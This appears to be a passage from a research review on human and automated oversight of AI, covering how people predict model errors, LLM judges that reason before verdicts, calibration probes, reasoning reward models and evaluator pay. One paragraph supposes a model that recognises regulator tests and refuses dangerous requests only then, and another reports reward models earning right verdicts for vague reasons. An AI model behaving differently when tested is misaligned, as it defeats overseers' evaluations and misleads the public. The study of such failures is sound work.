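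To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't. BERT, an older language model, was trained on these judgements and could predict fairly well which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one.

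The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. For each question, let y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the probability people give to its being right. The score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

which rewards belief in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the doubt counts. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 describes someone who needs to be 50% sure, and α = 99 describes someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

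GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The ranking at 99% is weak evidence for this, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions.

The level of the scores is more striking. At that threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. The figure was about the same for every other model. But people had seen only one answer, often to an unrelated question, and didn't know which model had written it, so someone who has used a model for months should do better.

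Some failures would surprise even an experienced user. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, worked out which position one football player held after a series of swaps, but got a nearly identical question about another player wrong. It also solved a problem about saving and spending but failed at a line of arithmetic.

### Predicting an AI and predicting a person

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people foresee an AI's failures with how well they foresee another person's. In June 2022, 119 students played 30 rounds of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of each of 40 recorded landing attempts and predicted whether it would succeed. An AI had flown half of the attempts and a skilled person the other half, and each had succeeded 60% of the time.

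| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Successes predicted, pilot known | 62% | 70% |
| Failures predicted, pilot known | 54% | 66% |
| Successes predicted, pilot not known | 59% | 66% |
| Failures predicted, pilot not known | 58% | 66% |

Students were better at predicting the person than at predicting the AI, whether or not they knew which one was flying. The researchers attribute this to differences in flying style. People tend to steady the ship above the middle of the screen and then descend, while the AI came down outside the flags and slid across the ground into place. The AI's successful approaches must have looked like mistakes to someone used to human landings.

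The published figures imply that students correctly predicted about 58% of the AI's landings. They would have scored 60% by predicting success every time, which is the equivalent of the deference baseline, so their effort gained them nothing. They also didn't notice the difference between the pilots and thought they had predicted both equally well.

Students who landed more successfully themselves predicted the AI no better, although they thought they had. A student whose own success rate was 10 points higher expected to get about 2 points more of the predictions right. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that knowing the subject helps, because most students never landed at all, so the experiment included few experts. Everyone could also tell a landing from a crash, so nobody lacked the kind of knowledge that the evaluator lacks in the morphine example. The better players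 instead lacked experience of how this AI flew.

Both studies tested AI systems far behind current ones, so the percentages they report are not a good guide to today's models. A newer model may fail less often, but its failures will still be hard to predict if it solves problems in unfamiliar ways.

### Learning from feedback

The students got no feedback on their predictions. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested what people can learn when they find out after every answer whether the AI was right.

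Each of 200 people watched 50 brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, a simulated AI answered which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence, and the person judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could use only the AI's confidence to judge its answers, half of which were counted as right. For some people the AI's confidence was a fair guide, for others it was too high or too low, and for the rest it was reversed, so that the AI was right more often when its stated confidence was low.

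| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 judgements | Accuracy, last 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Like the ward manager in the earlier example, they could predict errors without knowing the true answer or how the AI worked.

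The reversed AI was much harder to predict. In this group, 44% of people were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 judgements, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that a person gives to its being right, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. On average, people started with b at about 0.6, so when the AI reported 50% confidence, they thought it was about 65% likely to be right. They also started with a positive w, since they expected the AI to be right more often when it was more confident. After each answer, the formula adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the result was.

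A person can correct for an overconfident AI mainly by lowering b, but to correct for a reversed one, she has to lower w below zero. Those who learned to do this reached an average w of −2.15. The others stopped near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to trust the AI less when it was more confident.

Reversed confidence also occurs in real models. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested were right less often when they reported high confidence than when they reported low confidence, so an evaluator who relied on their reported confidence would have trusted them more in the cases where they were wrong more often.

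Conditions in the dot experiment were very favourable in other respects. The AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that someone who read it perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. People also saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. If a model is right 95% of the time, an evaluator has to go through about 500 answers to see that many. She also has to find out which ones were wrong, and oversight usually lacks that information. A supervisor could supply some of it by mixing in questions with known answers, but what evaluators learn from those will help with other questions only if the model's confidence is related to its accuracy in the same way on both.

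### Allowing for what the evaluator believed

A developer might be able to allow for an evaluator's mistaken beliefs even when nobody can correct them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to do this for models trained on human feedback.

The main example comes from a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. Their approval then rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could have credited their approval to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

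The theory describes behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball". Let λᵢ be how far feature i is really present, εᵢ how far the evaluator believes it is present, and Rᵢ how much she values it. The behaviour's true value to her and the feedback she gives are then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ

feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ

Ordinary training treats the feedback as the true value, which is a mistake whenever the evaluator's beliefs are wrong. Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the λs and εs. The developer then works out the Rs from the feedback and uses them to calculate the true value.

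In an example with invented numbers, the features are grasping and hovering. The hand hovers, but the evaluator believes it has grasped the ball and gives a score of 10. The developer can infer that she values grasping at 10, but he has learned nothing about how she values hovering, because she never believed she was seeing it. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. If he then shows her a video from the side, where she can see that the hand is only hovering, and she gives a score of 0, he knows both values and can score any combination of the two.

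They prove that feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across everything she sees, are varied enough. Mathematically, each real combination of features must be a weighted sum of combinations that she has at some point believed in. A belief model with this property is called complete. Some prior knowledge of her values can make up for a lack of variety. In one of their examples, a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid that the evaluator sees only from below. Her feedback leaves some values undetermined unless the developer also assumes that she doesn't care which way round the scene is.

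No developer could list everything an evaluator notices and believes. Lang and Forré therefore show that an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough, as long as it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building it from a large AI model, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts that people use.

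The work is theoretical and includes no experiment. The hardest requirement is knowing what the AI did. In the morphine example, a developer could interpret the evaluator's approval correctly only if he knew that the conversions were wrong, and then he would hardly need her verdict on them. He could still learn from her approval that she wants correct conversions, but this kind of information is more useful when evaluators' values are less obvious. Written reasons could help with the other requirement, knowing what the evaluator believed. For example, the comment "Good, it picked up the ball" reveals an evaluator's mistake that a score of 10 would hide.

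### Asking developers to forecast test results

Developers also have to predict where their models will fail, because no set of tests can cover everything users will do. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes testing how well they can do it. His main example imagines a regulator that has to approve high-risk models before release:

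1. The developer submits a model with the results of its own tests, and the regulator builds a new set of tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new tests on the model.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to them in detail.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed.
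5. The developer answers yes or no.
6. The regulator compares these answers with what the model actually does.

A developer that does little better than chance at predicting where its model will be wrong probably doesn't understand how its own test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

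This task tests predictions of success and failure directly, unlike most of the prediction tasks in earlier experiments. The chance score depends on how often the model fails. If it fails nine tests in ten, a developer who predicts failure every time will score 90%. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a group of outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power was used to train it. If the developer gave probabilities, the regulator could also use the Brier score to distinguish a confident mistake from a near miss.

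If a developer underestimates a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon, the public may suffer, while an overestimate mostly wastes the developer's time. But a regulator that punishes only underestimates will encourage developers to overestimate their models. Chan suggests penalising developers who consistently overestimate and grading the reasoning behind each prediction. Developers could presumably learn to write plausible rationales for cautious guesses, so a consistent record of accurate predictions seems harder to fake.

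Chan also doubts that asking developers to forecast test results will always be worth the trouble. A regulator with time to write new tests could run them without asking for forecasts, and a model that passes may be safe even if the results surprised its developer. If nobody can predict the results well, forecast scores also won't separate careful developers from careless ones. The case for forecasts is strongest where tests can't cover the situations that matter, because a developer's record of correctly predicting new results gives some reason to believe its claims about untested situations.

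A model that can tell when it is being tested would weaken that reason. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests whenever they look like test questions but sometimes grants them in ordinary use. Its developer could score 100% by predicting a refusal on every one of the regulator's tests and still be wrong about what the model will do after release. A high score would therefore be much weaker evidence that the developer can predict the model in ordinary use. A low score would still be a bad sign, since a developer who can't predict a model even in tests is unlikely to predict it elsewhere.

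The problem is that the model can recognise the tests, so limiting what the developer knows about them wouldn't help. A regulator could make some tests harder to recognise by building them from real users' requests. It could also approve a one-month limited release first and have the developer forecast how often reviewers will find harmful answers in a random sample of the conversations.

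## Language-model judges that write reasons before the verdict

Developers with thousands of conversations to review often use an LLM judge instead of people. Usually the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question, or scores a single answer. If a developer also wants reasons, the judge can write them before or after its verdict.

### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then picks one and adds it to the text, and it never changes an earlier token.

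Suppose a judge compares two answers to the warfarin question. Answer A says that ibuprofen is safe, and answer B says that it isn't. If the judge has to start with its verdict, the probabilities of "A" and "B" depend only on the prompt. If it first writes that both drugs promote bleeding, those words become part of the text from which it computes the two probabilities, and "B" will probably become more likely. With x for the prompt, r for the reasons and v for the verdict, the probability of a verdict is

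P(v | x, r) if the reasons come first

P(v | x) if the verdict comes first

Reasons that follow a verdict can defend it or contradict it, but they come too late to change it.

The first prompt below is a shorter version of one in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The second reverses the order.

| Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|
| Act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to the question below. | Act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to the question below. |
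| Consider accuracy, relevance and detail. Ignore the answers' order and length. | Consider accuracy, relevance and detail. Ignore the answers' order and length. |
| Explain your evaluation. After your explanation, write A, B or C (for a tie). | Write A, B or C (for a tie). After your verdict, explain your evaluation. |

Reasons written after the verdict can't affect it, but the instruction to explain could still shift the verdict a little because the instruction is part of the prompt. Many recent models also reason privately before they write anything the user sees, so asking them for the verdict first changes only the order of the visible text.

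Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they affect the verdict. A judge may lean so strongly towards one answer from the start that it writes only reasons for that answer, and it would have reached the same verdict without them.

Most experiments compare judges that give reasons before the verdict with judges that give none. A judge that gives none is a fair substitute for one that gives reasons afterwards, because reasons written after the verdict can't change it.

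### Accuracy and cost

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested three small open models from the Qwen 3 family, which have an optional "thinking" mode for writing out reasoning before the answer. The models picked the better of two answers in RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known preferences, and saw every pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for the largest of the three (4 billion parameters) and the computation each method needed.

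| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0× |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2× |
| Written grading criteria | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
| Thinking first | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

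Thinking before the verdict raised average accuracy from 79% to 90% and used less than twice the computation. Almost all of the gain came from hard chat and reasoning tasks, where the judge has to work something out.

On safety questions, written criteria did better than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety mostly means applying a policy. The criteria spelled out that policy, and a judge can't work out through reasoning a rule it hasn't been given. Reasoning also can't make up for a lack of ability. Even with thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 47% right on hard chat and 48% on safety, slightly worse than chance.

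Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less likely to change its verdict in response to irrelevant additions. When the researchers had another model pad the worse answer with extra words, the judge kept its verdict 83% of the time with thinking and 74% without. When they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, it kept its verdict 92% of the time with thinking and 87% without.

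### Easy and hard comparisons

Feng and colleagues used a procedure called SAGE to test 13 models, most of them much larger. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, and had every judge compare every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality.

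SAGE measures consistency instead of accuracy. Its first score is the share of answer pairs on which a judge contradicts itself when the two answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once, so the second score is also a minimum count of the judge's errors.

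A consistent judge can still be wrong, and one that called every pair a tie would get a perfect consistency score. But on the questions with known answers, the models that contradicted themselves more also tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across the 13 models.

The judges normally wrote their reasons before giving a verdict. The researchers then repeated the test but told the judges to give only the verdict. The table shows how often six of the judges contradicted themselves.

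| Judge | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 15% | 44% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 13% | 47% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 15% | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 36% | 57% | 63% |

On easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, though the change was tiny for three of those six.

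Feng and colleagues think that weak judges need to explain their verdicts and the best ones don't, but the figures fit this only loosely. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini improved most on hard pairs when they stopped explaining, yet both had been among the least consistent judges when they explained. The effect seems to depend on the model, so a developer would have to test the judge it plans to use.

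Writing an explanation first could make a judge less consistent if two good answers differ in several small ways. The judge may happen to write about clarity when it sees the answers in one order and about completeness when the order is reversed, and so pick a different winner each time.

When Feng and colleagues had judges write grading criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, contradictions on hard pairs fell by 16%. This suggests that the judges had been contradicting themselves partly because they changed their criteria from one comparison to the next. People aren't much more consistent, since when different graduate students judged the same hard pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted a third of the time.

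### Why reasoning narrows a judge's scores

A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 9 computes a probability for each score before it writes one. It might assign 50% to 6, 40% to 7 and 10% to 5. Developers usually keep only the score the judge writes, here 6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely a judge's probabilities were spread across the possible verdicts. They used the standard deviation, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. In every case they list for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the spread was smaller when the judge reasoned first. These are the figures for RewardBench.

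| Judge and task | Reasons first | No reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

They attribute the narrowing to the judge's commitment to a single line of reasoning. Suppose a judge is equally likely to praise an essay's structure and score it near 8, or to criticise its evidence and score it near 4. Once the judge has written the praise, it puts nearly all the probability on scores close to 8, and the final probabilities don't show that it could as easily have given a 4.

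For a score s and reasons r, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r])

The variance in a judge's scores is the sum of two parts. The first is the average variance left after the judge has written its reasons, and the second is the variance in the average score from one set of reasons to another. If half the sets of reasons lead to scores around 8 and half to scores around 4, each with a standard deviation of half a point, the first part is 0.5² = 0.25 and the second is 2² = 4. A single run contains only one set of reasons, so it shows only the 0.25.

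Writing reasons before the verdict can also reduce accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B score two answers separately and counted the higher score as its choice. It was right 69.6% of the time with reasons and 72.2% without. When they instead used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, it was right 72.7% of the time with reasons and 79.3% without. For GPT-4o, reasons changed the accuracy of the average score by less than one percentage point.

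Averaging helps mostly by breaking ties. Without reasons, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and the researchers gave half credit for a tie. The right answer had the higher average in 72% of those pairs, a gain of 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 points. That is nearly all of the difference in accuracy between using the most likely score (84.0%) and using the average (88.0%). When a judge reasons first, its score distribution has almost no spread, so its slight preferences are harder to recover by averaging.

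Writing reasons first still helped the smaller models when they had to name the better of two answers directly. In an extreme case, Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on the MT-Bench comparisons when it didn't write reasons first.

These results are compatible with the gains from thinking that Jayarao and colleagues found. The Qwen models in their study have a dedicated reasoning mode, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi asked older models for a brief explanation. The loss of spread matters little if the reasoning solves the problem, but reasoning that only puts an initial judgment into words removes information about the judge's uncertainty without improving the verdict.

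A judge that has worked out the right answer should be more certain than before, so a narrow spread isn't in itself a calibration error. But GPT-4o's spread of 0.002 means it was almost completely certain of its choices between two answers, and it earned only about 88% of the credit for them. People who explain a hypothesis also tend to become surer of it, although nothing suggests that the mechanism is the same.

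### Estimating when a judge is wrong

LLM judges tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it. A developer can instead run the judge ten times, at ten times the cost, and count how often it gives the same verdict. The runs can follow different lines of reasoning, so the count reflects some of the variation that a single run doesn't show.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, estimated confidence from the model's internal activity instead. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, h, that it uses to choose the next one. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

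p = w · h + b

Here p is the estimated probability that the verdict is right. The researchers took h from the last token, after the judge had reasoned and described its own uncertainty. They chose w and b to minimise the Brier score on comparisons with known answers. They did not change the judge, and the probe added almost no computation.

The table gives the expected calibration error on two sets of comparisons that the researchers did not use to train the probes. JudgeBench is the harder set.

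| Source of the confidence | Llama 70B, JudgeBench | Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | Llama 70B, RewardBench | Qwen 32B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own statement | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.224 | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Linear probe | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.106 |

On JudgeBench, the probes were clearly the best calibrated, and agreement among runs was less well calibrated than asking the judge directly. Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

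The probes' confidence estimates were too low on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues note that the judges get most of this easier set right, so a judge that reports near-certainty on every verdict looks well calibrated there. Cautious estimates may still be preferable where a wrong verdict is dangerous, because the probes marked fewer verdicts as high-confidence and a larger share of those were right.

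A developer who uses a probe should check it on cases about as hard as those the judge will evaluate. Probes also require access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually give to people who use their models over the internet.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

Some evaluation tools save money by not having the judge write anything. They compare the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token, and record the more probable letter as the verdict.

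But many judges wouldn't have started with a letter. If a judge's most likely opening is "Let's compare", it may give both letters a probability close to zero, and the slightly higher one still gets taken as the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared verdicts obtained this way with those the same judges reached when they could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary. It tested five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a single character, but for 49% of pairs in one set of technical questions, Qwen3-8B failed to open with a verdict in at least one order.

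The researchers swapped the order of the two answers and counted how often the judge's preferred answer changed. On 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict both times, the forced reading changed 90% of the time and the written verdict changed 47% of the time. The forced reading picked whichever answer was shown first in 827 of its 829 reversals. An auditor who used the forced reading would greatly overstate how much the order of the answers affects the judge.

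Accuracy hardly changed, moving by less than a point in seven of ten conditions. A method that always picks the first answer is right exactly half the time when each pair appears in both orders. The judges' accuracy on these pairs was also close to chance when they could write reasons first, so it could not fall much when they were forced to give a verdict without them.

A judge that opens with a letter may still go on to argue for the other answer. This happened on 5.5% of the pairs where Qwen3-4B opened with a letter, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini and none for Llama 3.1 8B. The later reasons can't change the opening letter, but a supervisor could use these contradictions to choose which verdicts to recheck.

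Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge would have opened with a verdict. This rate is hard to guess in advance; for Qwen3-8B, changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised it from 51% to 68%. Only the Qwen judges had enough pairs without an opening verdict to compare the two methods, so the size of the distortion in other models is unknown. The same check would be sensible when averaging a judge's scores without letting it reason, since that method also relies on probabilities for tokens the judge might not have written next.

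### Reward models trained to reason

Older reward models return only a number for each output a chatbot produces in training. Generative reward models write an evaluation first and then pick the better of two answers.

Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning. The model judges each pair of answers several times, and training reinforces the attempts that chose the answer people preferred. This also reinforces the reasoning in those attempts, whether or not it was sound.

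Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well judges' reasons match those of human experts. They started from comparisons for which experts had explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate points. A judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another language model paired them with the experts' points. Each of the judge's reasons could count for only one point, so a single vague reason couldn't match everything. If the experts gave nₖ points for comparison k, and Sₖ is the total of the match scores (each from 0 to 1) under the best pairing, rationale consistency over N comparisons is

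RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred answer B and made four points: answer A never named the product, used hashtags and ran over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and made three of the four points, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but made none of the points and scored 0. It cited B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that described the text as under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters.

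Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term researchers usually reserve for a model that behaves well in training to conceal different aims. Nothing here suggests concealment. Rationale consistency is best read as a test of whether a judge notices what experts notice. A judge with a low score may still have good reasons, because two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, much as Sullivan and colleagues' participants highlighted different words for the same label. Even when the score is high, the stated reasons may not have produced the verdict.

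Training on verdicts alone made this worse. The judge could earn the reward without doing the work of checking details. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 in the starting model to 0.21, and the judge's reasons became vaguer. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

The researchers then rewarded good reasons as well:

reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

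The verdict reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The rationale reward is higher when the reasons that match the expert's points come early in the list. Each matching reason's score is the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and the reward is the sum of these scores divided by the number of expert points. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the second and fifth match, it is (1/2 + 2/5)/4 = 0.23.

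| | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, same kind of data as in training | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14-billion-parameter judge | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30-billion-parameter judge | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gain in rationale consistency was much smaller on creative writing, where the starting model had already scored 0.24 and the combined reward mostly prevented a decline. A chatbot trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

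Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons, and it then gave verdicts that didn't follow from them. Because the judge wrote the reasons first, they could have shaped the verdict, but the reward didn't depend on whether it used them.

### Explanations that are true but don't help

A judge's verdict also depends on what the developer asks it to judge. Arunkumar V (2026) tested this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, using explanations of refused requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies it. A language model explains that the family's assets are too high. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

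An explanation has *recourse validity* if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved. Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let C be the cited facts that the applicant could change without asking for something different. The explanation is valid only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

so it has to include at least one fact from every set. In the housing example, R₁ contains the assets and R₂ the home. Citing the assets leaves R₂ untouched.

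Arunkumar V built working versions of seven rule systems, including food assistance, student aid and software access control, so a program could compute which explanations were valid. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of the systems' decisions. A language model identified the facts each explanation cited. In a sample of 200 explanations, its reading led to the same conclusion about validity as a human's 95% of the time.

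When a refusal had several reasons, the models' explanations were valid between 23% and 99% of the time. The strongest models did best, at 92% or more. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%, but most of the reasoning models fell below 80% on refusals with four or more independent reasons. Telling models to name every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%. In a test with three small models, asking them what the applicant should change made almost no difference.

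### What to ask the judge

Three language models then each judged 2,800 of these explanations. Given the rules and the application, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation's reasons were correct, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. All three questions were in one prompt.

The study scores these ratings with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC used earlier for discrimination. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation is rated higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is again chance level.

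| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, "Are the reasons correct?" | AUROC, "Would acting on it work?" | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The correctness question scored low for two reasons. First, the judges were poor at telling whether an explanation named a rule that was really behind the refusal, and their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56. Second, they gave nearly every explanation a 4 or 5, which left little room to separate true explanations from false ones.

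But a perfect judge of correctness would have done no better at finding the valid explanations. A program that checked exactly whether each explanation named a real reason had an AUROC of 0.49 for recourse validity, about the same as chance. When a decision has several reasons, an explanation can name a real one and still give advice that doesn't work. A developer who cares whether the advice works has to evaluate that directly, because judging truth more accurately won't measure it.

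When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with one question per prompt, the outcome question did as well as before, at 0.97, but the quality question fell from 0.94 to 0.89. In the joint prompt, the judge had rated quality just after considering whether the advice would work, and those earlier tokens could influence the quality rating just as reasons written before a verdict can. A developer who tests a quality question in a long questionnaire and later uses it alone may therefore find that the judge does worse than it did in the test.

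This is good evidence for asking a strong judge to predict an outcome, though the advantage over a quality rating is smaller than the advantage over a correctness rating. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on the outcome question and 0.89 on the quality question when each was asked alone. Qwen3.8 27B did worse on the outcome question than on quality, at least in the joint prompt. Predicting the outcome requires a calculation, and Qwen may not have been able to work through the rules reliably.

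A developer can also check the answer to an outcome question more directly than a quality rating of 4 out of 5, however strong the judge is. The developer can make the suggested change on a sample of cases and compare the result with the judge's prediction. This is how Arunkumar V could tell that two of the judges were reliable and one wasn't.

The housing judges had every relevant rule in the prompt, and those rules determined the outcome. A judge of the warfarin answer has no such list, so predicting what would happen to a patient who followed the advice takes the same medical knowledge as deciding whether the advice is correct. Asking about the outcome might still remind the judge to consider the patient's other medicines, but the denial experiment doesn't test that.

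Training a model on an outcome question can also reward explanations that cite irrelevant facts. An explanation that cites every fact the applicant could change will always pass the test of recourse validity, no matter how many of them had nothing to do with the refusal. Arunkumar V therefore also reports the share of cited facts that contributed to the refusal. Even among explanations that passed the test, the specific changes that three small models suggested to applicants worked only 59% to 64% of the time, because an explanation can name the right fact but propose the wrong change to it.

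## Incentives, error rates and fair comparisons

How well Arunkumar V's judges did depended on what they were prompted to do. Human evaluators also respond to what earns them money, which may not be what they were instructed to do.

### What the pay rewards

A developer who doesn't have the correct answers could pay evaluators for agreeing with the model. Evaluators would then earn the most by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. Paying per item has a similar effect, because accepting an answer takes seconds and checking it can take minutes.

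Paying for accuracy can fail too. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. One study paid a $5 bonus to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, people can earn such a bonus by always agreeing with it. Of the papers reviewed, 41 mentioned only a base payment, and just 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results.

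Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the trade-off between effort and accuracy as a formula. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), she earns most by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and an evaluator would give up 1p to avoid the effort of solving the problem, the last term is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. An evaluator who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time. If she earns the same whatever she answers, γ and β are both zero and solving the problem is never worth the effort.

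The proposed remedy is a bonus for people who solve the problem correctly themselves. Holstein and colleagues tested it on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves. The AI was right on about half the photographs.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
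|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | – | 3p | 6p |
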